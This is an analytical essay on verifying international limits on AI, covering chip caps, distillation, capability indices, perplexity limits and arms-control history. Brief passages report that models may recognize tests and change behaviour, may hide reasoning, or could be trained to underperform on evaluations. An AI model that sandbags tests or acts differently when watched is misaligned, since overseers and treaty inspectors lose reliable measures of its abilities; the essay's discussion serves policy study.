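Running a model for longer improves its results without any further training. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the model with 500 billion parameters uses about 10¹² operations per token. A cyberattack attempt that used 100 million tokens, the most that the AI Security Institute allowed Mythos Preview, would take about 10²⁰ operations. Training the model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for 600,000 such attempts. If Northland and Southland train equally good models under the same cap but Northland has ten times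 as many chips, it can make ten times as many attempts in a day.

A cap on chips covers all of these uses, because training, reinforcement learning and attacks all run on the same hardware, but it also covers every other use of AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and around half of that went to serving its users instead of research. Five American companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, own about 71 percent of the world total. Most AI chips are war potential, and a government can put them to military use much faster than it could arm a passenger liner. A cap tight enough to restrain military AI would also limit a large part of the economy.

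### Copied and stolen models

A country can also get a good model with much less computing power through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. Hindustan Times describes a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after training on 800,000 examples written by a stronger DeepSeek model. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, a distilled model kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities using 3 percent of the training compute.

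Chinese companies appear to be distilling American models on a large scale. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum 2026) argues that distillation leaves export controls on chips too weak to preserve an American military lead.

The gap between American and Chinese models is smaller than the gap in chips would suggest. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) reports a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets China close roughly half of it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to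 Chinese AI?* also puts the lead at 13 to 14 months if China could not follow the United States, but it counts other ways of following besides distillation. Chinese developers also read American research, hire people who know what has worked and save effort by not repeating failures.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the lead that a ratio of chips gives. If a 16-fold advantage gives 13 months, each of its four doublings gives a little over three. A 5:3 advantage is about three-quarters of a doubling, or less than two and a half months. That is much less than the roughly six months that China now recovers by following American developers. By this estimate, Southland could almost erase Northland's advantage under a 5:3 cap by copying Northland's models.

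A distilled model can match the one it imitates with less computing power, but distillation alone will not make it better than that model. Northland could also make copying harder. Anthropic says its recent countermeasures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. The measures might cost the company 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, and it expects that distillers may find ways around them.

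A counting rule could add the computing power used to train the original model to the total for a distilled model that imitates it. If Southland uses 10²⁴ FLOP to copy a model that Northland trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the total for Southland's model would be 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But inspectors would have to prove where the training examples came from, and similar answers from the two models would not be enough to prove it.

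Stealing a model's weights takes no training compute, so under a cap on training runs, Southland could have Northland's best model while its own training total stood at zero. A cap on chips would be more useful because, as ChinaTalk points out, a country needs chips to run a stolen or distilled model at scale. Even under that cap, Southland could use the model for a few important tasks, such as looking for flaws in one military network.

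### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026. It is the best evidence so far on how far capabilities can diverge from training compute. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff.

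Scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8). The company made about two years of progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it attributed most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, though the figure comes partly from informal polls.

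METR found that a faster rise in training compute did not cause the speedup in progress. It did not find that training compute had stopped growing or mattering. A rival who tracked only Anthropic's training compute would have missed the speedup.

The evidence has some large gaps. METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than most real work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3-fold or threefold. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment.

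Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Governments would have the same reason for secrecy. Adjusting a 5:3 cap for better algorithms would require each side to disclose how efficient its methods were, and inspectors would want to know how those methods worked. In 1929 the American navy would not even show the British the values it had assigned to their cruisers.

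### Revising the cap

A cap loses its meaning gradually, so the parties could update it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centers. They accept that technical thresholds are always imperfect and want governments to monitor and renegotiate them.

The parties would have to agree on how far to lower a limit as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP has to fall to 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years to keep the same effect. If they become ten times as efficient each year, it has to fall to 10²³. Both rates are consistent with the evidence, so the parties would be arguing over a 37-fold difference. The side with better algorithms would also have the most to lose from a correction. Lower thresholds would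 cover many more companies and universities, and lower caps on chips would mean scrapping or sealing machines that businesses use every day.

A fixed cap on computing power could still slow AI progress considerably. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold. Effective training compute, which combines the two, then grows 15-fold a year, or 3.9 doublings. If the cap stops the growth in computing power, algorithms still add 1.6 doublings a year, so the cap removes about 60 percent of the growth. If algorithms instead improve tenfold a year, the cap removes about 40 percent.

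The effect could be larger, because algorithmic progress seems to depend on computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88 percent of the gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale) to changes that help more as training runs get bigger. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design in tiny experiments and 26 times as efficient in experiments 30 times larger. Without bigger training runs, developers would gain less from such changes. However, the study extrapolates its results to training runs about 100,000 times larger than its biggest experiment.

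Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* by assuming that spending on computing power also pays for better algorithms. In their model, when computing power grows more slowly, so does the length of tasks that AI can complete. But the model excludes by assumption the possibility that would worry negotiators most, that AI improves its own software so quickly that it needs no additional chips.

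Whether that can happen depends on how hard new improvements are to find. Epoch AI describes the usual test. If doubling all the research done so far more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, then better AI produces more research, which produces still better AI, and progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. If it less than doubles efficiency, the process dies out. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. The Epoch AI article leans toward the view that a shortage of computing power would hold back this feedback loop, partly because ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones. It also notes that better training data might get around the shortage.

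METR did not expect computing power to be a significant bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months, although its view changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic was free to buy more chips, so this is weak evidence about a laboratory under a cap. AI systems that do research need chips both to run on and for the experiments they design. A cap on the size of training runs would not limit most of that research, since a state could stop training large models and still run a million copies of an old one as researchers. Under a cap on chips, each added copy would leave less computing power for experiments, training or paying customers.

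## Could an agreement count scores on tests of AI models?

In December 2026 Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that many took far less. A treaty that covered only training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed these models. An agreement could test finished models instead. A good test should detect any improvement, whether it came from more chips, a better algorithm or a copied model.

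### One index from many tests

Developers usually test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Models soon score near the maximum. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. Understanding AI, a newsletter, points out that about 6.5 percent of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93 percent by answering correctly.

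The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining benchmarks of different difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, used about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Researchers look for the values that best fit all the known scores, using an S-shaped curve such as

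score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Suppose that Northland's best model has a capability of 6, Southland's has 5, and every slope is 1:

| Benchmark | Northland's model | Southland's model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (D = 0) | 99.75% | 99.33% | 0.4 points |
| Hard (D = 4) | 88.1% | 73.1% | 15 points |

The models' scores barely differ on the easy benchmark, although the difference in capability is the same in both rows. The index can also compare models tested on different benchmarks if enough other models were tested on both.

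Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 154, with a confidence interval of 151.5 to 158.4. Anthropic's own version of the index relies mostly on private benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones, according to an online reference page titled *Epoch AI*. On Anthropic's version, its best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. But Anthropic tested its own models with the best internal settings and OpenAI's with the public settings, so part of the three-point gap may come from the difference in settings. The British and American navies had a similar problem when one counted in legend tons and the other in standard tons.

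The index also has no natural zero. The three-point gap is 1.7 percent of Astra's score. If Anthropic subtracted 100 from every score, the gap would still be three points, but it would be 3.9 percent of Astra's score. A treaty could set a maximum score or a maximum gap on such a scale, but a 5:3 ratio of scores would be meaningless.

### The length of task a model can finish

METR uses a unit that is easier to picture, the time a task takes a person. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

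Suppose a model succeeds at 90 percent of tasks that take a person 10 minutes and 50 percent of tasks that take a person two hours. Its time horizon is two hours, however quickly the model works. If its success rate falls with task length along the usual curve, the same model has an 80 percent horizon of about 25 minutes and a 99 percent horizon of about 40 seconds. An army that wanted software to work almost every time would care more about the 99 percent horizon.

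Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks, because the tasks are no longer hard enough for the best models. In METR's earlier results, time horizons doubled about every four months. At that rate, the confidence interval covers about 15 months of progress.

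*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published for METR in November 2026, added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models continued to improve quickly where software could check the answer but did worse where success was harder to define. When models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff found none of the results useful.

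Revising the tasks in a test changes the scores of existing models. When METR revised its test suite in January 2026, its estimates of the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent (METR 2026). The ratio of GPT-5's time horizon to GPT-4's therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 or 3.6, depending on the version of GPT-4. If Northland and Southland had agreed to a fixed ratio of time horizons the month before, the revision would have put one of them in violation even if neither had trained a new model.

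Other researchers have found that the method is better at tracking progress than at measuring a single model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but that a plausible systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

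### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers give the model a passage that it has not seen in training, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. They then average over the tokens that actually come next:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the actual token).

Suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.77. A lower figure means better predictions, and a perfect predictor would score 0. Developers also call this number the pretraining loss, because pretraining, the first stage of training, works by reducing it.

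In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures and proposed using them as a shared measure for safety. The right-hand column below converts each figure into a typical probability (the geometric mean), assuming natural logarithms:

| Model or event | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the actual token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
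| OpenAI's models begin solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Pachocki argues that perplexity will stay informative as new benchmarks replace old ones. Developers can also measure it before the later stages of training, so it could give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Unlike a count of computing operations, it reflects improvements in algorithms.

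Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to exceed a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. The proposal does not set a number for the first limit. OpenAI's strongest internal model had already reached 0.732, which is not far from the range that worries Pachocki.

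Pachocki lists four weaknesses of perplexity. Companies use different test text and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't directly measure performance on any task people care about. It leaves out progress made after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of what people write is unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, smaller changes in the score will correspond to larger jumps in ability.

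OpenAI's history already shows the weakness about later training. Mowshowitz notes that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models were almost three years apart. In that time, OpenAI developed reasoning models and greatly improved its models' abilities. A limit set in 2023 at a perplexity slightly below GPT-4's would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

### Anthropic's reply

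Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's losses and called the measure an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as a limit. Anthropic's losses fall from 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an internal model. As Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, each company measures loss on its own data in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared with OpenAI's.

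Kaplan's best evidence came from OpenAI's curve. The capability scores are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Three of Anthropic's models had almost identical losses of about 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Reinforcement learning accounts for most of these differences. METR also found that the relationship is unstable. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as before, but the capability index has not sped up similarly.

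Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily make its model's loss look worse than necessary. The developer could change how it ends pretraining, train the model partly for another goal, or test it on text in an unfamiliar format, and then recover the performance with reinforcement learning. This would cost the developer little, because customers don't pay for a low loss. But it could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying.

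Finally, Kaplan thinks that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. An automated audit of four recent Claude models found less misbehavior in the ones with stronger pretraining. Scores, where lower is better, went from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan accepts that this is weak evidence, since the audit covered only four models and the largest was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. Kaplan also concedes that models with stronger pretraining may be able to do more of their reasoning without showing it.

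Anthropic would keep perplexity as a warning sign and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had already proposed combining perplexity with other measurements, so the two companies disagree less than their headlines suggest. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) favor even a simple version of OpenAI's plan as a start, although they think reinforcement learning on existing base models might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

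### Different text and different tokenizers

A model's perplexity depends partly on its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose Northland's tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and Southland's cuts it into 200. Both models predict the passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. Northland's log-perplexity is 200/250 = 0.80 and Southland's is 200/200 = 1.00, so Northland's model looks better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens solves this, because both models then have a loss of 0.20 per byte, or about 0.29 bits per byte in the unit engineers normally use.

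Microsoft has shown that two companies can measure perplexity in the same way. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation text and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies use the same tokenizer. For comparisons with other companies, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested using bits per byte, according to Mowshowitz.

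Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI's figures come from its internal codebase, which a Chinese model might predict poorly because OpenAI's programmers have their own habits. OpenAI's models might predict a Chinese company's code poorly for the same reason. The text also has to stay secret until the test, because a model that has trained on it can predict it almost perfectly. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could easily prepare a shared set of text for the leading companies. Rival governments would first have to find one they both trusted with the text.

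### From a safety limit to a military balance

Pachocki's proposal is for companies that share an interest in not losing control of AI. Suppose Northland and Southland adopted the same measure to preserve the balance between them. Northland's best model is at 0.73, Southland's is at 0.80, and they agree that neither will go below 0.70. Northland would soon have to stop, while Southland could keep improving until it caught up. That is acceptable if the aim is safety, but Northland would have agreed to give up its lead.

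They could instead require Southland to stay 0.05 behind. But how much a gap of 0.05 matters depends on the unknown floor. Moving from 0.75 to 0.70 removes a third of the error above the floor if the floor is 0.60, but only a ninth if it is 0.30. Northland's advantage could therefore grow even though the gap between the scores stayed the same.

Kaplan's argument that looking less capable hurts companies also would not apply to a model that only a military or intelligence agency uses, because the agency has no customers. A limit on scores, like a count of models, would not account for how many copies each side has the chips to run.

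Breakout would also be a danger. Larsen and colleagues point out that researchers could keep finding better algorithms while a cap prevented their company from using them. If the company then broke the limit, it could very quickly reach the capabilities it would have had without the cap, and anyone who stole the algorithms could do the same. This was less of a problem for the Washington treaty because a country that renounced it still needed years to build a battleship.

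### What does "months behind" mean?

China is seven months behind if its best model today is about as good as the best American model was seven months ago. The usual reference is Epoch AI's estimate that the gap has averaged about seven months since 2023. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind because it matched GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek had claimed that its model was roughly level with much newer ones.

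Evaluators disagree even about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. CAISI found it widening, while The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, showed it holding steady. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that a UK AI Security Institute study found it shrinking. The institute put the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

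The gap between the best American and Chinese models looks very small when expressed as a percentage. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7 percent in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October. A difference of a few percent can correspond to a lag of many months, as the easy benchmark in the Northland and Southland example shows. Negotiators on each side could therefore cite a respectable source for the figure they preferred.

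The same gap in months is also a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Anthropic's released models gained about 1.3 points a month on the company's index between June 2024 and February 2025, and 1.9 a month from then until August 2026. A seven-month gap therefore equaled about 9 points at the earlier rate and 13 at the later one. Southland could stay exactly seven months behind while its models fell further behind in capability.

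Most estimates also date models from their public release. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead because American companies often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. In ChinaTalk's view, China is closest in coding, where it has copied the most. An average over many subjects would hide this, and coding may matter more than most subjects for hacking and for AI research.

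Nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be before it could slow down, and got no clear answer. Qian says many Americans think China is winning, even though the Epoch index has consistently put China behind, because they look at electricity, talent or the popularity of Chinese models. An agreed score would not end that argument, just as what analysts said about warheads did not stop American senators from objecting to unequal launcher totals.

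### Scores that are too high or too low

Developers can raise a model's test score by training it on similar problems. CAISI's results suggest that this may have happened with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model scored 90 percent on a public test of scientific reasoning, one point below Claude Opus 4.6, but only about 32 percent on an unpublished cybersecurity test, against 71 percent for GPT-5.5. Takoe Kino, a Russian site, notes that the gap was widest on the two tests that CAISI keeps private, so nobody else can reproduce the result. DeepSeek may have trained its model for the public tests, or the model may simply be worse at hacking.

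Private tests are harder to train for, but the rival has to trust whoever wrote them. If Northland and Southland each wrote half the problems, each would know the answers to its own half. Tests with few problems are also easier to train for. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes people for drawing conclusions about the United States and China from only 14 tasks in one range of METR's test. A developer could raise its model's time horizon considerably by training it in the skills those tasks require.

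Under a treaty that capped scores, however, each side would want its models to look weak. A model's owner could give it less computing power during the test or train it to fail certain questions. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a company could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign a probability of zero to any token containing a Z, and since −ln(0) is infinite, one such token in the test would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but there are subtler ones, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method is cheating or just research.

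A model might also score below its ability without its owner causing it to. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that a model may recognize a test and change its behavior, so the test can overestimate or underestimate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. OpenAI expected models to behave better when they knew they were being tested, but in one study, models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. That research was about good behavior, not ability, but a model that can recognize a test could also choose to do worse on it.

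A high score on a fresh test is good evidence that a model can do something, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it can't. Auditors can make low scores more reliable by briefly training the model to bring out hidden abilities, as Larsen and colleagues suggest. This requires access to the model itself, which a government would be reluctant to give a rival.

Testers also have to know that the model exists. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3, almost 7 points above its best released model. In his account of METR's study of Anthropic, Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration in the company's progress is clear only when its internal models are included. Anthropic published its internal models' scores voluntarily. A rival that tested only the released models would have underestimated Anthropic by several months of progress, and it might never learn of a model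 a military had trained for itself.

### Do scores predict military usefulness?

Researchers designed these scores to track progress in AI, and the scores may not predict even civilian usefulness very well. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The tasks that models could complete in real work were much shorter than the forecasts implied, and the gap was growing. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks that favor clear-cut tasks, which are easier to score. Military staff work is rarely clear-cut, and an enemy is trying to make it harder.

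A single index also averages abilities that a military would value differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on olympiad mathematics, about the same as the best American models, but it scored less than half as high as GPT-5.5 on the cybersecurity test. An agency planning to break into foreign networks would learn more from the cybersecurity result than from an average of the two.

A military could check whether a score is useful by giving several staffs the same planning exercise, each with a model that scores differently on the index. If the staffs with higher-scoring models made better plans faster, the index would have some military meaning, at least for planning. If all the staffs did equally well, or if a shortage of missiles determined the result, a treaty that limited scores on the index would limit the wrong thing.

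Narrow tests that resemble the military task, such as the hacking tests of Claude Mythos Preview, are more promising because they measure abilities close to those an attacker would want.

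## How far could limits on AI be verified?

Suppose Northland and Southland agree to limit their chips, their training runs or their models' test scores. Each will want evidence that the other is keeping the agreement, but the inspections that provide it may also expose the inspected country's military weaknesses.

### Too little access or too much

Coe and Vaynman put this problem into a model of two states. Let Southland be the state that might arm and Northland the state that watches it. In each period Southland can secretly try to arm, at a cost of k, and it succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, Northland detects the attempt with probability τ. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, Southland will keep the deal if

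[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

where S is what the deal is worth over having none, and G is what Southland would gain by becoming armed. The left side is what Southland can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

If S = 20, G = 50, k = 2 and λ = 0.2, the condition becomes 4 + 16τ ≥ 8, so Northland needs at least a 25 percent chance of detecting an attempt. If its rival could arm faster, raising λ to 0.4, the condition becomes 8 + 12τ ≥ 18 and Northland needs at least an 83 percent chance.

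Southland can raise τ by admitting inspectors. If the inspectors learned only whether Southland was arming, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. But access also improves Northland's prospects in a war. Beyond some level of access, Northland would do better to use what it had learned to attack than to keep the deal. Suppose Southland can safely allow a detection chance of up to 60 percent. A deal is then possible if Northland needs 25 percent, but not if it needs 83 percent.

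Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of a failure is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing international inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the premises of the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programs and guarding Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

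Britain had a similar worry about inspection between the world wars. The naval treaties needed no inspectors because spies and newspapers could follow the building of a battleship, but limits on armies and air forces would have needed them. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that inspectors might find some stocks of war material "dangerously low". Ministers feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

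Inspections became acceptable in the talks that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive plants. It later narrowed its proposal to inspections at one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

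The INF case is the best evidence for the theory, because the same two states negotiated over the same missiles and agreed after the inspection procedures changed. But the Soviet Union also had a new leader by then, Gorbachev. According to New Books Network, Vaynman argues in a later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), that political change of this kind can itself make agreements possible. Coe and Vaynman also calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure shows how important the cases are, but not how much of the spending safer inspections would have prevented.

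### Telling military from civilian use

How much access inspectors need depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe use two variables, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, based on the technology's physical features, how a country develops it, where it deploys it and how quickly it could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more likely inspectors are to learn about things the agreement does not cover.

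Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time. A few examples:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Warships, armored vehicles, aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology | Modern biotechnology, drones, cyber weapons, satellites since about 1970 |

Civilian uses have caused little difficulty for limits on long-range missiles. For warships and aircraft, states have relied on their own intelligence or restricted what inspectors could see. Nuclear technology requires intrusive inspections, but states tolerate them because a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that require intrusive inspections but would reveal much more about those forces. The only agreement they found there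 was the ban on biological weapons, which has no standing verification system.

In the 1960s the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal to freeze missile numbers, but in 1972 it signed SALT I, which limited them. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the growing differences between military missiles and space rockets. In 1962 American intelligence knew where the Soviet space program's main facilities were, but the program shared its boosters and launch sites with the military. By 1971 the military missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. Better satellites and these differences probably both helped. If the differences were important, governments could make limits on AI easier to verify by keeping military and civilian computers apart, as well as by building better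 sensors.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because military software looks much like civilian software and both will be everywhere. This is a forecast, since AI was not among the 24 technologies they studied, and only five of those were in the dead zone. The forecast is also more convincing for software than for the chips that run it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) places large clusters of chips between missiles and biotechnology. The clusters are conspicuous, but a single one may do commercial, intelligence and military work. An inspector could much more easily confirm that a cluster exists than determine what it is doing.

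### Who decides how much verification is enough?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. According to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the United States had suggested 20 inspections a year in 1960 and reduced this to seven in February 1963. The Soviet Union had offered three in 1960, then none, and now said it might agree to two or three.

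No seismologist could have shown that seven was the right number. Suppose that seismographs record 20 suspicious tremors a year in the Soviet Union and inspectors visit some of them at random:

| Secret tests among the 20 tremors | Chance that 3 inspections find at least one | Chance that 7 inspections find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 5 | 60% | 92% |

A government that fears a single secret test would think even seven inspections too few, while one that cares only about a long series of tests might accept three. Scientists can estimate the percentages, but politicians have to decide which violation matters and how much risk to take. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

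Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, proposed a compromise. His *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* pointed out that about three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kuril Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. The United States could accept three inspections a year anywhere in the Soviet Union if it got two more for the Kurils alone. Wiesner thought this would deter secret tests about as well as five inspections anywhere, while exposing less of what Moscow wanted to hide.

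The two governments did not close the gap. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect without inspections. It did not ban underground tests, and nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades.

### A detectable quantity and a warning time

Nuclear inspectors have set numerical thresholds for how much material could be enough for a bomb. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons can run reactors if they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting material to make bombs. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing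 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into bomb components, assuming it had prepared everything else. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, plutonium in used reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Inspectors therefore have to check stores of plutonium metal much more often than reactor fuel.

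These numbers are also partly a matter of judgment. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites estimates that a bomb could require considerably less material than the IAEA's significant quantities. Lowering those quantities would mean more frequent or more thorough inspections, which member states would have to pay for and tolerate.

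An AI agreement could use a limit on training compute as its significant quantity. The warning time would then be how long a cluster takes to reach the limit. The table assumes that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 40 percent of its peak:

| Size of cluster | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
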